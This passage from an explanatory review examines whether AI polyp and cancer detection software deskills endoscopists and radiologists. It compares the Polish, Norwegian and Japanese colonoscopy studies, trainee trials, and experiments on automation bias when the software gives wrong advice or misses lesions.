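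Zhou finds the argument hard to support without checking whether the control group's doctors in each trial had used AI. The argument also depends on AI having caused the fall in Poland. If changes in the patients or workload caused it instead, 22.4% was the right figure to compare AI with, and the three-point gain was real.

The VA study is hard to reconcile with a large effect of this kind. Its control facilities had not received the software, so alternating between AI and unaided work could not have lowered their ADR. At the facilities that did receive it, the ADR rose by 4.2 points from its starting level, whereas the Polish centres' overall rate fell. Some of the gain in other trials may still be an artefact of a lowered ADR in the control group. Researchers could check by comparing each doctor's ADR in the control group with that doctor's ADR before the trial, or by seeing whether the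 control group's ADR declines during the trial.

Doctors in the ACCEPT trial alternate between days with and without AI. If using AI weakens their unaided searching, the trial could overstate how many cancers the software prevents.

### Lost skill or less effort

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that detection fell mainly because doctors made less effort. They assume that people who get used to decision support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Romańczyk told NPR that doctors are "subconsciously waiting for the green box" and paying less attention. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wrote the editorial published with the study, suggested causes closer to lost skill, including weaker search habits and pattern recognition, according to *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025).

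In support, Budzyń and colleagues cite the reduced eye travel at Würzburg and an experiment in which non-experts read mammograms less well when they expected help from AI. Neither study involved months of AI use. Hulleman, who helped run the mammogram experiment, doubts that the Polish doctors had lost much skill: "I think three months seems like a very short period to lose a skill." Osmani also wondered whether the doctors had simply changed their habits.

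The doctors' limited exposure to AI makes a real loss of skill even harder to believe. They performed 734 colonoscopies with AI, an average of about 39 each, though counting screening patients and the early colonoscopies that the researchers left out would raise that figure. In the same months, they performed almost as many without AI (648, or about 34 each), after careers averaging 27.6 years.

Budzyń and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out that the doctors' performance had drifted for unrelated reasons. They argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time. If that is right, a loss of skill through AI is also less likely.

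Doctors' effort could drop within days. But they knew when the software was off, and that no green box could appear on those days. For reduced effort to explain the fall in detection, waiting for the box would have to be an automatic habit, or the doctors would have to care less about searching thoroughly in general. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, raised the second possibility with the Science Media Centre. He said it would be a problem if experts put less effort into their own decisions because AI was there.

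van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, propose something in between, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A colonoscopist might spend less effort on scanning the picture and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this is harmless as long as doctors keep enough unaided skill for the times when the software fails or misleads them.

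The Polish figures show little sign of such a trade. If doctors had exposed the bowel wall better while the software monitored the screen, the ADR in AI-assisted colonoscopies should have risen above its earlier level. It was lower, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The timing of the fall would help to separate the explanations. If doctors lost skill, the ADR on non-AI days should decline gradually from December to March. If they made less effort, it could drop almost at once, and might be lowest on the first non-AI day after a run of AI days. If the patients changed, the drop should follow the suspension of screening on 1 January. Budzyń and colleagues give a single figure for the whole period after AI was introduced, and they left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, which removed the weeks when a sudden drop would have been easiest to see.

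The right response for hospitals depends on whether doctors lost skill or put in less effort. According to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, Ahmad recommends regular practice sessions without AI and guidelines for monitoring performance. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule similar sessions and separately audit each doctor's results with and without AI. Practice could restore faded skills, but it looks less promising for a drop in effort, since the Polish doctors already worked without AI about half the time and their ADR on those days was still low. Separate audits might help more, because doctors would see the difference in their own figures.

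Other letters discussed doctors and lesions that the study left out. Kyle Lam wrote about less experienced doctors, who may be affected more because they are still learning to search. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov wrote about sessile serrated lesions, which the study did not count in its ADR. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect could be larger for these lesions, since they take more mental effort to recognise, and said that trials should test whether it is larger for these lesions and for less experienced doctors.

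Their reply is more cautious than their early comments to the press. They call the study hypothesis-generating and say the field now needs trials to establish whether the effect is real. In June 2026 Mori again said that more studies were needed (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). By then Mori had also worked on a Norwegian study that found no similar fall in detection after doctors stopped using the software (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

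## The Norwegian and Japanese studies: unaided detection held steady

Doctors at three Norwegian clinics found polyps about as often after a period of working with CADe as they had before it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the software to raise detection while it was on and doctors to keep the gain afterwards, but they found no measurable lasting gain or loss. In Yokohama, Japan, unaided detection also held steady over three years in which doctors worked partly with AI. Both results weigh against the fall in detection in Poland, though neither rules out a smaller fall.

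### Before, during and after AI in Norway

Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice. Each doctor worked first without CADe, then with GI Genius, then without CADe again, with a target of at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began. The other six had done more than 1,000.

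The outcome was PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national endoscopy registry uses it as a stand-in for ADR because a doctor can record it without waiting for a laboratory report.

| PDR-5 | Before CADe | With CADe | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
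| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| All 13 doctors | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but the experienced doctors did not benefit. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp of this size were 43% higher than before (odds ratio 1.43, uncertainty range 1.11 to 1.84). PDR-5 rose with CADe for all seven doctors in this group and fell for all seven once it was removed.

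The inexperienced doctors' detection was practically the same in the last phase as in the first, according to the researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The group's overall rate still rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, equal to more than half of its earlier gain, mostly because the stronger doctors did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average detection from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every doctor had repeated their own first-phase rate, the group would have reached 35.8%.

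### How large a loss could have gone unnoticed

"No deskilling observed" means only that any change was too small to tell apart from chance. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that range would lower a PDR-5 of 28.3% (odds of 0.395) to about 23% (odds of 0.300).

| Group | PDR-5 before CADe | Odds ratio after removal | Later rates compatible with that range |
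|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | 27% to 39% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 23% to 31% |
| All 13 doctors | 29.7% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 26% to 32% |

So the experienced doctors' unaided detection rate could have fallen by about five percentage points, as much as the VA's facilities gained from AI, without the study showing it.

The study was rather small for the question. Pedersen and colleagues planned it to detect a change from 30% to 35%, which by the standard formula takes about 1,370 colonoscopies in each phase. They reached that number only with both groups combined. For the inexperienced doctors alone, the study had less than an even chance of detecting a true fall of five points.

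The inexperienced doctors' patients also changed in ways that could hide a slight decline in the doctors' own detection. Their median age rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% to 15.1%. Doctors in this study found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with inflammatory bowel disease, so both changes should have raised PDR-5. The odds ratio of 1.03 is not adjusted for these changes, because Pedersen and colleagues' adjusted analysis included only factors that showed some link with detection when tested alone, and the change from the first phase to the last showed none.

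Growing experience could also hide a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and people who are still learning would normally improve in that time. That improvement could have offset any skill they lost from using AI. How much improvement to expect is uncertain, though. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' ADR stopped changing after an initial 300 colonoscopies. The problem is smaller for the experienced doctors, whose first and last phases were less than ten months apart and whose patients had a median age of 59 in both.

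Pedersen and colleagues classify three of the inexperienced doctors as deskilled, two as unchanged and two as upskilled. They classify half of the experienced doctors as deskilled and half as upskilled. But as in Poland, most of the doctors did too few colonoscopies for their individual changes to mean much.

### Polyps that PDR-5 leaves out

PDR-5 depends on doctors judging a polyp's size by comparing it with the forceps or wire snare, so a 4 mm polyp that looks like 5 mm counts. The inexperienced doctors had a higher PDR-5 than the experienced ones in every phase, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the inexperienced doctors either overestimated sizes or searched more carefully. Their median withdrawal time was ten minutes, against nine for the experienced group, but the registry's times are incomplete.

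A bigger limitation for this comparison is that PDR-5 ignores polyps under 5 mm. Those are the polyps that CADe mostly adds, and they are probably the ones doctors would start to overlook if they came to depend on it. In Poland the ADR fell while the detection of advanced adenomas stayed the same, which suggests that the missing adenomas were mostly small. PDR-5 would hardly register a loss like that. Both studies could therefore be right: doctors may have missed more tiny adenomas in Poland while doctors in Norway went on finding the larger polyps that matter more. (PDR-5 does have one advantage over ADR, which is that it includes serrated lesions.)

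The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been a weak test of deskilling because the software made so little difference to them. A doctor who pays little attention to the boxes doesn't come to rely on them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the tool and used it less effectively. Experience alone doesn't explain the lack of benefit, since Calafiore reports that detection rose at the VA regardless of the doctor's skill level.

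### Three years in Yokohama

Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked detection there from January 2021 to December 2023. They excluded colonoscopies by novices, then matched the remaining patients in the two groups by age, sex, reason for the examination and bowel cleanliness. That left 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe and 2,356 without. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

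The software was EndoBRAIN-EYE, from Olympus. A conference summary of the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives an ADR of 40.5% with the software and 32.4% without it. Doctors also found more sessile serrated lesions with the software, but their detection of advanced adenomas did not increase.

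The researchers tracked unaided detection over time with a cumulative sum chart, which plots a running score that goes down when the doctor finds an adenoma and up when the doctor doesn't. A steadily rising score shows that detection is below standard, and a steadily falling one shows that it is above. The researchers assessed the score in blocks of 50 colonoscopies, separately for "high detectors", whose ADR had been at least 25% before the hospital introduced CADe, and "low detectors", whose ADR had been lower.

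In colonoscopies without AI, the high detectors' score dropped below the line for acceptable performance, which is a good result on this chart. The low detectors' score stayed between the lines for acceptable and unacceptable performance and showed no clear change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline and that the high detectors' learning had accelerated.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Regression to the mean could have lowered the high detectors' ADR, but their ADR held up. To show that CADe accelerated learning, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never used it. Over three years, doctors can also improve through practice, a colleague's advice or closer attention to their own figures. Pedersen and colleagues object that time and AI exposure increased together in the Japanese study, but the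 same objection applies to their own.

There is also little data on each doctor. The 53 doctors averaged about 44 unaided colonoscopies each over the three years, less than one block of 50. The curves therefore show how groups of doctors performed, and a group's curve can improve because its better members did more of the later colonoscopies, just as the mix of doctors inflated the 36.3% in Norway. The curves also begin when the software is already in use, so they are better at revealing a gradual decline than the sudden initial drop that a loss of effort might produce.

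The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill doctors. It also notes that all the data came from one hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team.

### Why the Polish result was different

The three studies differed in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Poland | Yokohama | Norway |
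|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI days | In rooms without AI, while other rooms had it | After AI was removed |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, seven of them inexperienced |
| Outcome | ADR | ADR | PDR-5 |
| Software | ENDO-AID | EndoBRAIN-EYE | GI Genius |
| Patients | Diagnostic | About two-thirds screening or after a stool test | Mostly with symptoms |
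| Length | About three months before and three after | Three years | Three phases over three and a half years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped (first row). They suggest that deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI regularly and fading once they stop. They did not test this hypothesis, which they offer to explain why the two studies disagree.

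The amount of AI use fits a temporary effect better than a lasting one. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 181 colonoscopies with AI, compared with about 39 in the Polish records. If using AI gradually reduced a doctor's skill, the loss should have been larger in Norway. A habit of waiting for the AI's box could form and disappear quickly.

A temporary drop should appear at the start of the last phase, followed by a recovery. The experienced doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies in that phase, so a recovery within the first few dozen would barely affect their overall rate. Pedersen and colleagues looked for a link between PDR-5 and time, in three-month steps, and found none. But they counted the months from each doctor's first colonoscopy in the study, and the software was removed at a different point for each doctor.

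The Yokohama results are a problem for the hypothesis that regular AI use lowers doctors' unaided detection until they stop using it. Doctors there also worked without AI while the hospital was using it in other rooms, much as the Polish doctors did, and their unaided detection did not decline. Under the hypothesis, it should have been low throughout the three years. It may have been, if the drop came at the very beginning and the chart missed it. Otherwise, something particular to Poland, such as the upheaval in its screening programme that winter, becomes a more likely cause of the fall there.

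The true effect may also have been nearly the same in Poland and Norway. The odds ratio for unaided detection was 0.69 in Poland (0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 among experienced doctors in Norway (0.76 to 1.12), and the ranges overlap. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in fourteen. A true fall of three or four percentage points would fit both studies, though this comparison treats ADR and PDR-5 as the same measure.

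### Whether AI teaches trainees to search

Trainees have the most to gain from AI and perhaps the most to lose, because they are still forming their habits. ENDOAID-TRAIN, a randomised trial in Hong Kong, tested how much they gain while the software is on. Lau, Ho and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection*. The 22 trainees had each done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. A supervisor was in the room or next door, but the trainee carried out the whole withdrawal. The analysis covered 766 patients.

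| ENDOAID-TRAIN result | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR, all trainees | 57.5% | 44.5% |
| ADR, beginners (fewer than 200 colonoscopies) | 60.0% | 41.9% |
| ADR, intermediate trainees (200 to 500) | 56.5% | 45.5% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Patients who had harmless tissue removed | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| Withdrawal time, excluding treatment | 14.9 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

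With CADe, beginners found adenomas in a larger share of patients than intermediate trainees did without it. The gain came from adenomas of up to 10 mm. Trainees found larger ones in 7 patients with CADe and 16 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that CADe helped with large adenomas. Trainees also removed almost twice as many pieces of harmless tissue with CADe, an average of 1.17 per colonoscopy compared with 0.61. Most of the additional patients who had harmless tissue removed also had an adenoma removed, so the share who had only harmless tissue removed hardly differed (17.9% and 16.8%).

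Other trials in less experienced doctors also found gains, but smaller ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials, including ENDOAID-TRAIN, with 3,158 patients in all. The ADR was 46.2% with CADe and 38.2% without it. In one of the five, a Japanese trial, trainees with at most 20 previous colonoscopies missed 25.6% of adenomas with CADe and 38.6% without it, although their ADR was no higher with CADe.

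None of the five trials tested the trainees afterwards without AI. Altal and colleagues therefore say the trials support the claim that CADe helps trainees perform better while it is on, but didn't examine whether it makes them better at colonoscopy. They want AI judged the way teachers judge simulators, by whether the skill carries over to real patients. The distinction could matter for decades, because in research they cite, a trainee's ADR predicted detection after training and improved little from then on.

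Either result is plausible. A trainee who relies on boxes may get less practice at noticing subtle changes in the tissue, looking behind folds and deciding when a fleeting irregularity deserves a second look. But each box also shows the trainee where a polyp might be while they can inspect it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, suggest that even false alarms might help, because having to check so many of them could build a habit of thorough inspection.

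Orzeszko and colleagues have some evidence for this from Poland. They compared three doctors who had trained with ENDO-AID with three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They then reviewed the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training.

| First 1,000 unaided colonoscopies per doctor | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
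|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with a sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The AI-trained doctors' unaided ADR was higher than the others', when it should have been lower if training had left them dependent on AI. But the comparison involves only six doctors. In Norway, the seven inexperienced doctors' PDR-5 ranged from 22.0% to 46.2% before any of them used AI in the study, so a five-point gap between two groups of three is unremarkable. The six doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, they had different mentors, and Orzeszko and colleagues had no record of their ADRs during training. Withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies, so the extra minute is weak evidence that the AI-trained doctors had learned to look more carefully.

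The Norwegian study compares each trainee's performance before and after AI, which removes the differences between people, and it gives less reason to hope that AI teaches trainees. The inexperienced doctors averaged 93 colonoscopies with the software, and their improvement disappeared when they stopped using it. Those may have been too few to teach them anything lasting, since the Polish trainees did at least 500 colonoscopies during their training. Pedersen and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority for CADe, because these doctors benefit most while using it. They also see the results as evidence against a loss of skill, at least among inexperienced doctors, but changes in the patients, growing experience and small numbers could most easily have hidden a loss in that group.

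## Experiments in which the AI gave wrong advice or missed the lesion

Endoscopists follow wrong AI advice less readily than correct advice, but it still leads them to get some diagnoses wrong that they would have got right alone. The experiments that showed this used videos of polyps and of the oesophagus, and they mostly concern commission errors, in which doctors follow wrong advice. The clearest measurements of omission errors, in which doctors miss what the AI missed, come from mammography (breast X-rays). In one 2026 study, when the AI missed a cancer, readers found it little more than half as often with the AI as without it.

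### Wrong advice about polyps

In Würzburg, participants mistook normal tissue for polyps more often when it had a box around it. CADx software names a diagnosis, so it could mislead a doctor more directly. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested how 21 endoscopists responded to such diagnoses. Ten were experts with at least five years' experience, and the other 11 had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

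Each endoscopist watched 504 clips from real colonoscopies, each showing one lesion. In the first session, the GI Genius software only drew a box around the lesion. At least two weeks later, they watched the same clips with the box and the software's diagnosis, which could change from frame to frame between "adenoma", "non-adenoma" and no prediction. In both sessions, the endoscopists gave their own diagnosis and their confidence in it. In the second, they also stated what they thought the software's diagnosis and confidence were. The researchers checked every diagnosis against the laboratory result.

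None of the software's errors were planted. When endoscopists thought the software had given a clear diagnosis, that diagnosis was wrong about 15% of the time. The odds ratios below divide the odds of a correct diagnosis with the advice by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means the advice helped.

| Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis | All | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice was correct | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.65 |
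| When the advice was wrong | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| All lesions | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.61 |

If an endoscopist has a 50% chance of diagnosing a lesion correctly without AI advice, then by these ratios correct advice raises that chance to about 78% and wrong advice lowers it to about 35%.

In Reverberi and colleagues' study, endoscopists diagnosed 76.8% of the 504 lesions correctly without AI advice and 80.2% with it, a gain of about 17 lesions. The paper describes the overall benefit as seven correct diagnoses with AI for every five without it, which confuses odds with counts. All the endoscopists did the unaided session first, so practice may account for part of the gain, although nobody told them which answers had been right.

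Wrong advice harmed the experts more than the non-experts. Experts were more willing to accept a wrong "adenoma" label, which Reverberi and colleagues attributed to caution. Accepting that label means removing a harmless polyp, while wrongly accepting "non-adenoma" may leave a precancerous growth in place.

### How the endoscopists weighed the advice

Reverberi and colleagues treat a diagnosis as a belief that the doctor revises when new evidence arrives, roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes:

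**odds of adenoma after the advice = odds before it × (probability of this advice if the lesion is an adenoma ÷ probability of this advice if it is not)**

Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a polyp is an adenoma, and the software labels it "non-adenoma". When endoscopists rated the software's confidence as very high, it was right 90.9% of the time. With advice that reliable, the doctor's belief should fall to about 19%, and the diagnosis should change. When they rated its confidence as very low, it was right 66.7% of the time. The doctor's belief should then fall only to about 54%, and the diagnosis should stay the same. (This assumes that the software is equally reliable for both kinds of polyp and that its errors are unrelated to the doctor's.)

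When the endoscopists disagreed with the software, they switched to its diagnosis 28% of the time if they thought its confidence was very low and 89% of the time if they thought it was very high. They seem to have judged its confidence by how long a label persisted and how often the software gave no prediction. Their own confidence mattered less. They switched 70% of the time when they had been very unsure of their first diagnosis and 60% of the time when they had been very sure.

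The link with the software's confidence may be weaker than it appears. Endoscopists rated that confidence in the same session as they gave their final diagnosis, so coming to agree with the software's diagnosis may have led them to rate it as more confident.

An adviser who is usually right will sometimes mislead even a doctor who weighs the advice perfectly, so following wrong advice isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. In *Experimental evidence*, the software's accuracy was 72.9% when unclear outputs counted as errors and 84.9% when they were excluded. Doctors using the software reached 80.2%, so the paper's conclusion that doctor and AI together outperformed either alone holds only if every unclear output counts as an error.

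Doctors who simply accepted every clear label would have matched their actual score by getting just over half of the remaining lesions right. On average, then, they may have given the software too little weight. (One of the researchers, Andrea Cherubini, works for the developer of GI Genius.)

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the problem is not unique to AI.

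### Rejecting correct advice

The same doctors faced both problems in a trial on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower oesophagus changes in a way that can lead to cancer. Early cancers there are hard to see. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists*, Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had 22 endoscopists judge 96 videos, 51 of which showed cancer or precancerous changes. The AI coloured suspicious areas on the screen. On its own, it missed 4 of the 51 and raised a false alarm in 14 of the other 45.

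The endoscopists judged half the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the opposite order. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) sorted the judgements by whether the doctor and the AI had been right, and counted how often doctors changed their minds.

| Doctor's judgement without AI | AI's judgement | Cases | What the doctor did with AI |
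|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 640 | Changed to wrong in 11 (1.7%) |
| Correct | Wrong | 70 | Changed to wrong in 20 (28.6%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 240 | Changed to correct in 86 (35.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | Changed to correct in 5 (6.0%) |

Overall, doctors abandoned 31 of their 710 correct judgements (4.4%), but when the AI was wrong, they abandoned more than a quarter of their correct judgements. The 9% in the paper's abstract is the 11 cases in the first row as a share of all 122 changes of mind.

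Some of that may be because the videos were difficult. Without AI, doctors were right in only 45% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 73% of those it got right, so they may have been less sure of themselves in the cases it got wrong. Most of the 20 changes were probably commission errors, because 14 of the AI's 18 mistakes were false alarms.

Doctors rejected the AI's correct advice and kept a wrong diagnosis in 154 cases, but gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 20. In interviews, they often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI beyond that it "did not feel right".

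If doctors had always followed the AI, they would have got about 11 percentage points more cases right. Roser and colleagues estimate a gain of about 16%, but they don't subtract the 55 cases that doctors got right in the end and the AI got wrong.

*Enhancing human-AI collaboration* (Introzzi, Zonca and colleagues, 2023), a review of the psychology of colonoscopy, explains how doctors can trust AI too much or too little. People have an intuitive sense of how a colleague reasons, which helps them guess when the colleague is likely to be wrong. They have no such sense for AI, so they may rely on general trust or mistrust, or reject the software after one mistake that no human would make. People also tend to overrate their own judgement, which makes them discount good advice from anyone. The review recommends training doctors to predict when the software is likely to fail.

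### Wrong ratings and experience

Wrong advice did more damage in a deliberately misleading experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

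| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection here, but in the polyp experiment wrong advice harmed the experts more. The tasks may explain the difference. A colonoscopist who follows a wrong "adenoma" label errs on the safe side, whereas a wrong BI-RADS rating can be too low or too high.

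The drop in correct ratings also overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it is measured against ratings made with correct advice and so includes any help that advice gave. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that doctors might show less automation bias if they felt accountable for their own decisions. Training in AI may not be enough to prevent the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who did not.

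### Cancers that the software left unmarked

An ordinary clinical trial can't count omission errors directly. As *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) points out, doctors don't know what they have missed unless it shows up later. In an experiment, researchers can use old images in which they already know where the cancer is, including some in which the software failed to mark it.

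*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested how errors by the software of the time affected people reading mammograms. Twenty readers examined the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They could see the software's marks, which were wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers then judged the same mammograms without any marks. The readers with the software found fewer cancers on average, and the difference was largest for the cancers it had failed to mark. The two groups were made up of different people, so one may have been more skilled.

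A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem by testing the same people twice. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's health service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with marks from a commercial AI product. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 cancer-free cases.

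| Median of the ten readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share found of the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Share correctly cleared of the 14 cancer-free cases with false marks | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation, false marks | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

The typical reader found about ten of the unmarked cancers without AI but only five or six with it. This is a large omission effect in experienced professionals, though the study was small and its readers had little experience with AI.

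The second row is surprising because false marks made readers less likely to recall a healthy woman. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case. The AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious without AI, but two did when they saw the AI's marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

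Readers with AI may therefore have become less willing to recall women unless the AI indicated high confidence. That would reduce both false recalls and the detection of unmarked cancers. A larger study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), found the same combination. Radiologists working in pairs examined 379 women with cancer and 379 without. With AI, they found fewer of the cancers (284, compared with 307 without it) but correctly cleared more of the healthy women (326, compared with 255). They missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

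Not every experiment shows a loss. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on a 2025 study with 12 radiologists and 150 cases, in which overall accuracy improved with AI while sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. The radiologists could still have done worse on the few cancers that the AI missed, because averages over all cases can hide such a loss.

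Readers also sometimes dismiss correct marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, including 13 in which the AI had correctly flagged it.

These test sets contain far more AI errors than a reader would meet in practice. Frequent errors might teach readers to distrust the software, whereas they might not be on the lookout for rare ones. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that readers used to a good system might not notice if it got worse after an update.

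Results from large-scale screening are more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 participants, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). Any extra omission errors did not outweigh the benefit, though the trial could not show how many there were.

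In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) found that some effects of the computer's marks appear when researchers count results by lesion but can be hidden when they count by case. For example, a reader may recall a woman who has cancer because of a spot that isn't the cancer, and counting by case would score that as correct. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) has a similar weakness, since it counts patients with at least one adenoma rather than the adenomas themselves.

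### Failing to look or failing to recognise

Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues fixated about 6% less often on the cases with missed cancers, but the share of those cancers they found fell by almost half. A less active search therefore probably doesn't explain most of that drop. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, or not suspicious enough for a recall.

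*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) supports the idea that a mark can affect judgement as well as search. In one of its experiments, participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory found this in some, but not all, of its other experiments.

A misplaced mark could also draw doctors' attention away from a lesion. According to *The message matters* (2024), people miss more cancers when the software marks nothing or marks the wrong area than when they have no software.

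Readers who expect help may search less carefully even before any marks appear. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) examined whether this happens in mammography. The mammogram experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite suggests that non-experts do worse when they expect help. If so, expectation alone could cause omission errors in any part of the image.

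Software may hinder the best readers most on difficult cases. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that software helped weaker readers with easy cancers but hindered the six best readers with difficult ones. Averaging over all readers and cancers would have obscured both effects.

### From a still X-ray to a moving camera

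In the Barrett's trial, the AI missed four of the 51 cancers and precancerous areas. Six expert endoscopists assessed each of these four lesions and recognised them in 10 of the 24 assessments, whereas they found 83% of all the lesions without AI. Meinikheim and colleagues do not give separate results for the four lesions with and without AI, so the experts may have missed them because the AI did, or because they were hard for anyone to see.

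Mammogram readers have more time than colonoscopists. According to AuntMinnie, readers in the study by Taib and colleagues spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

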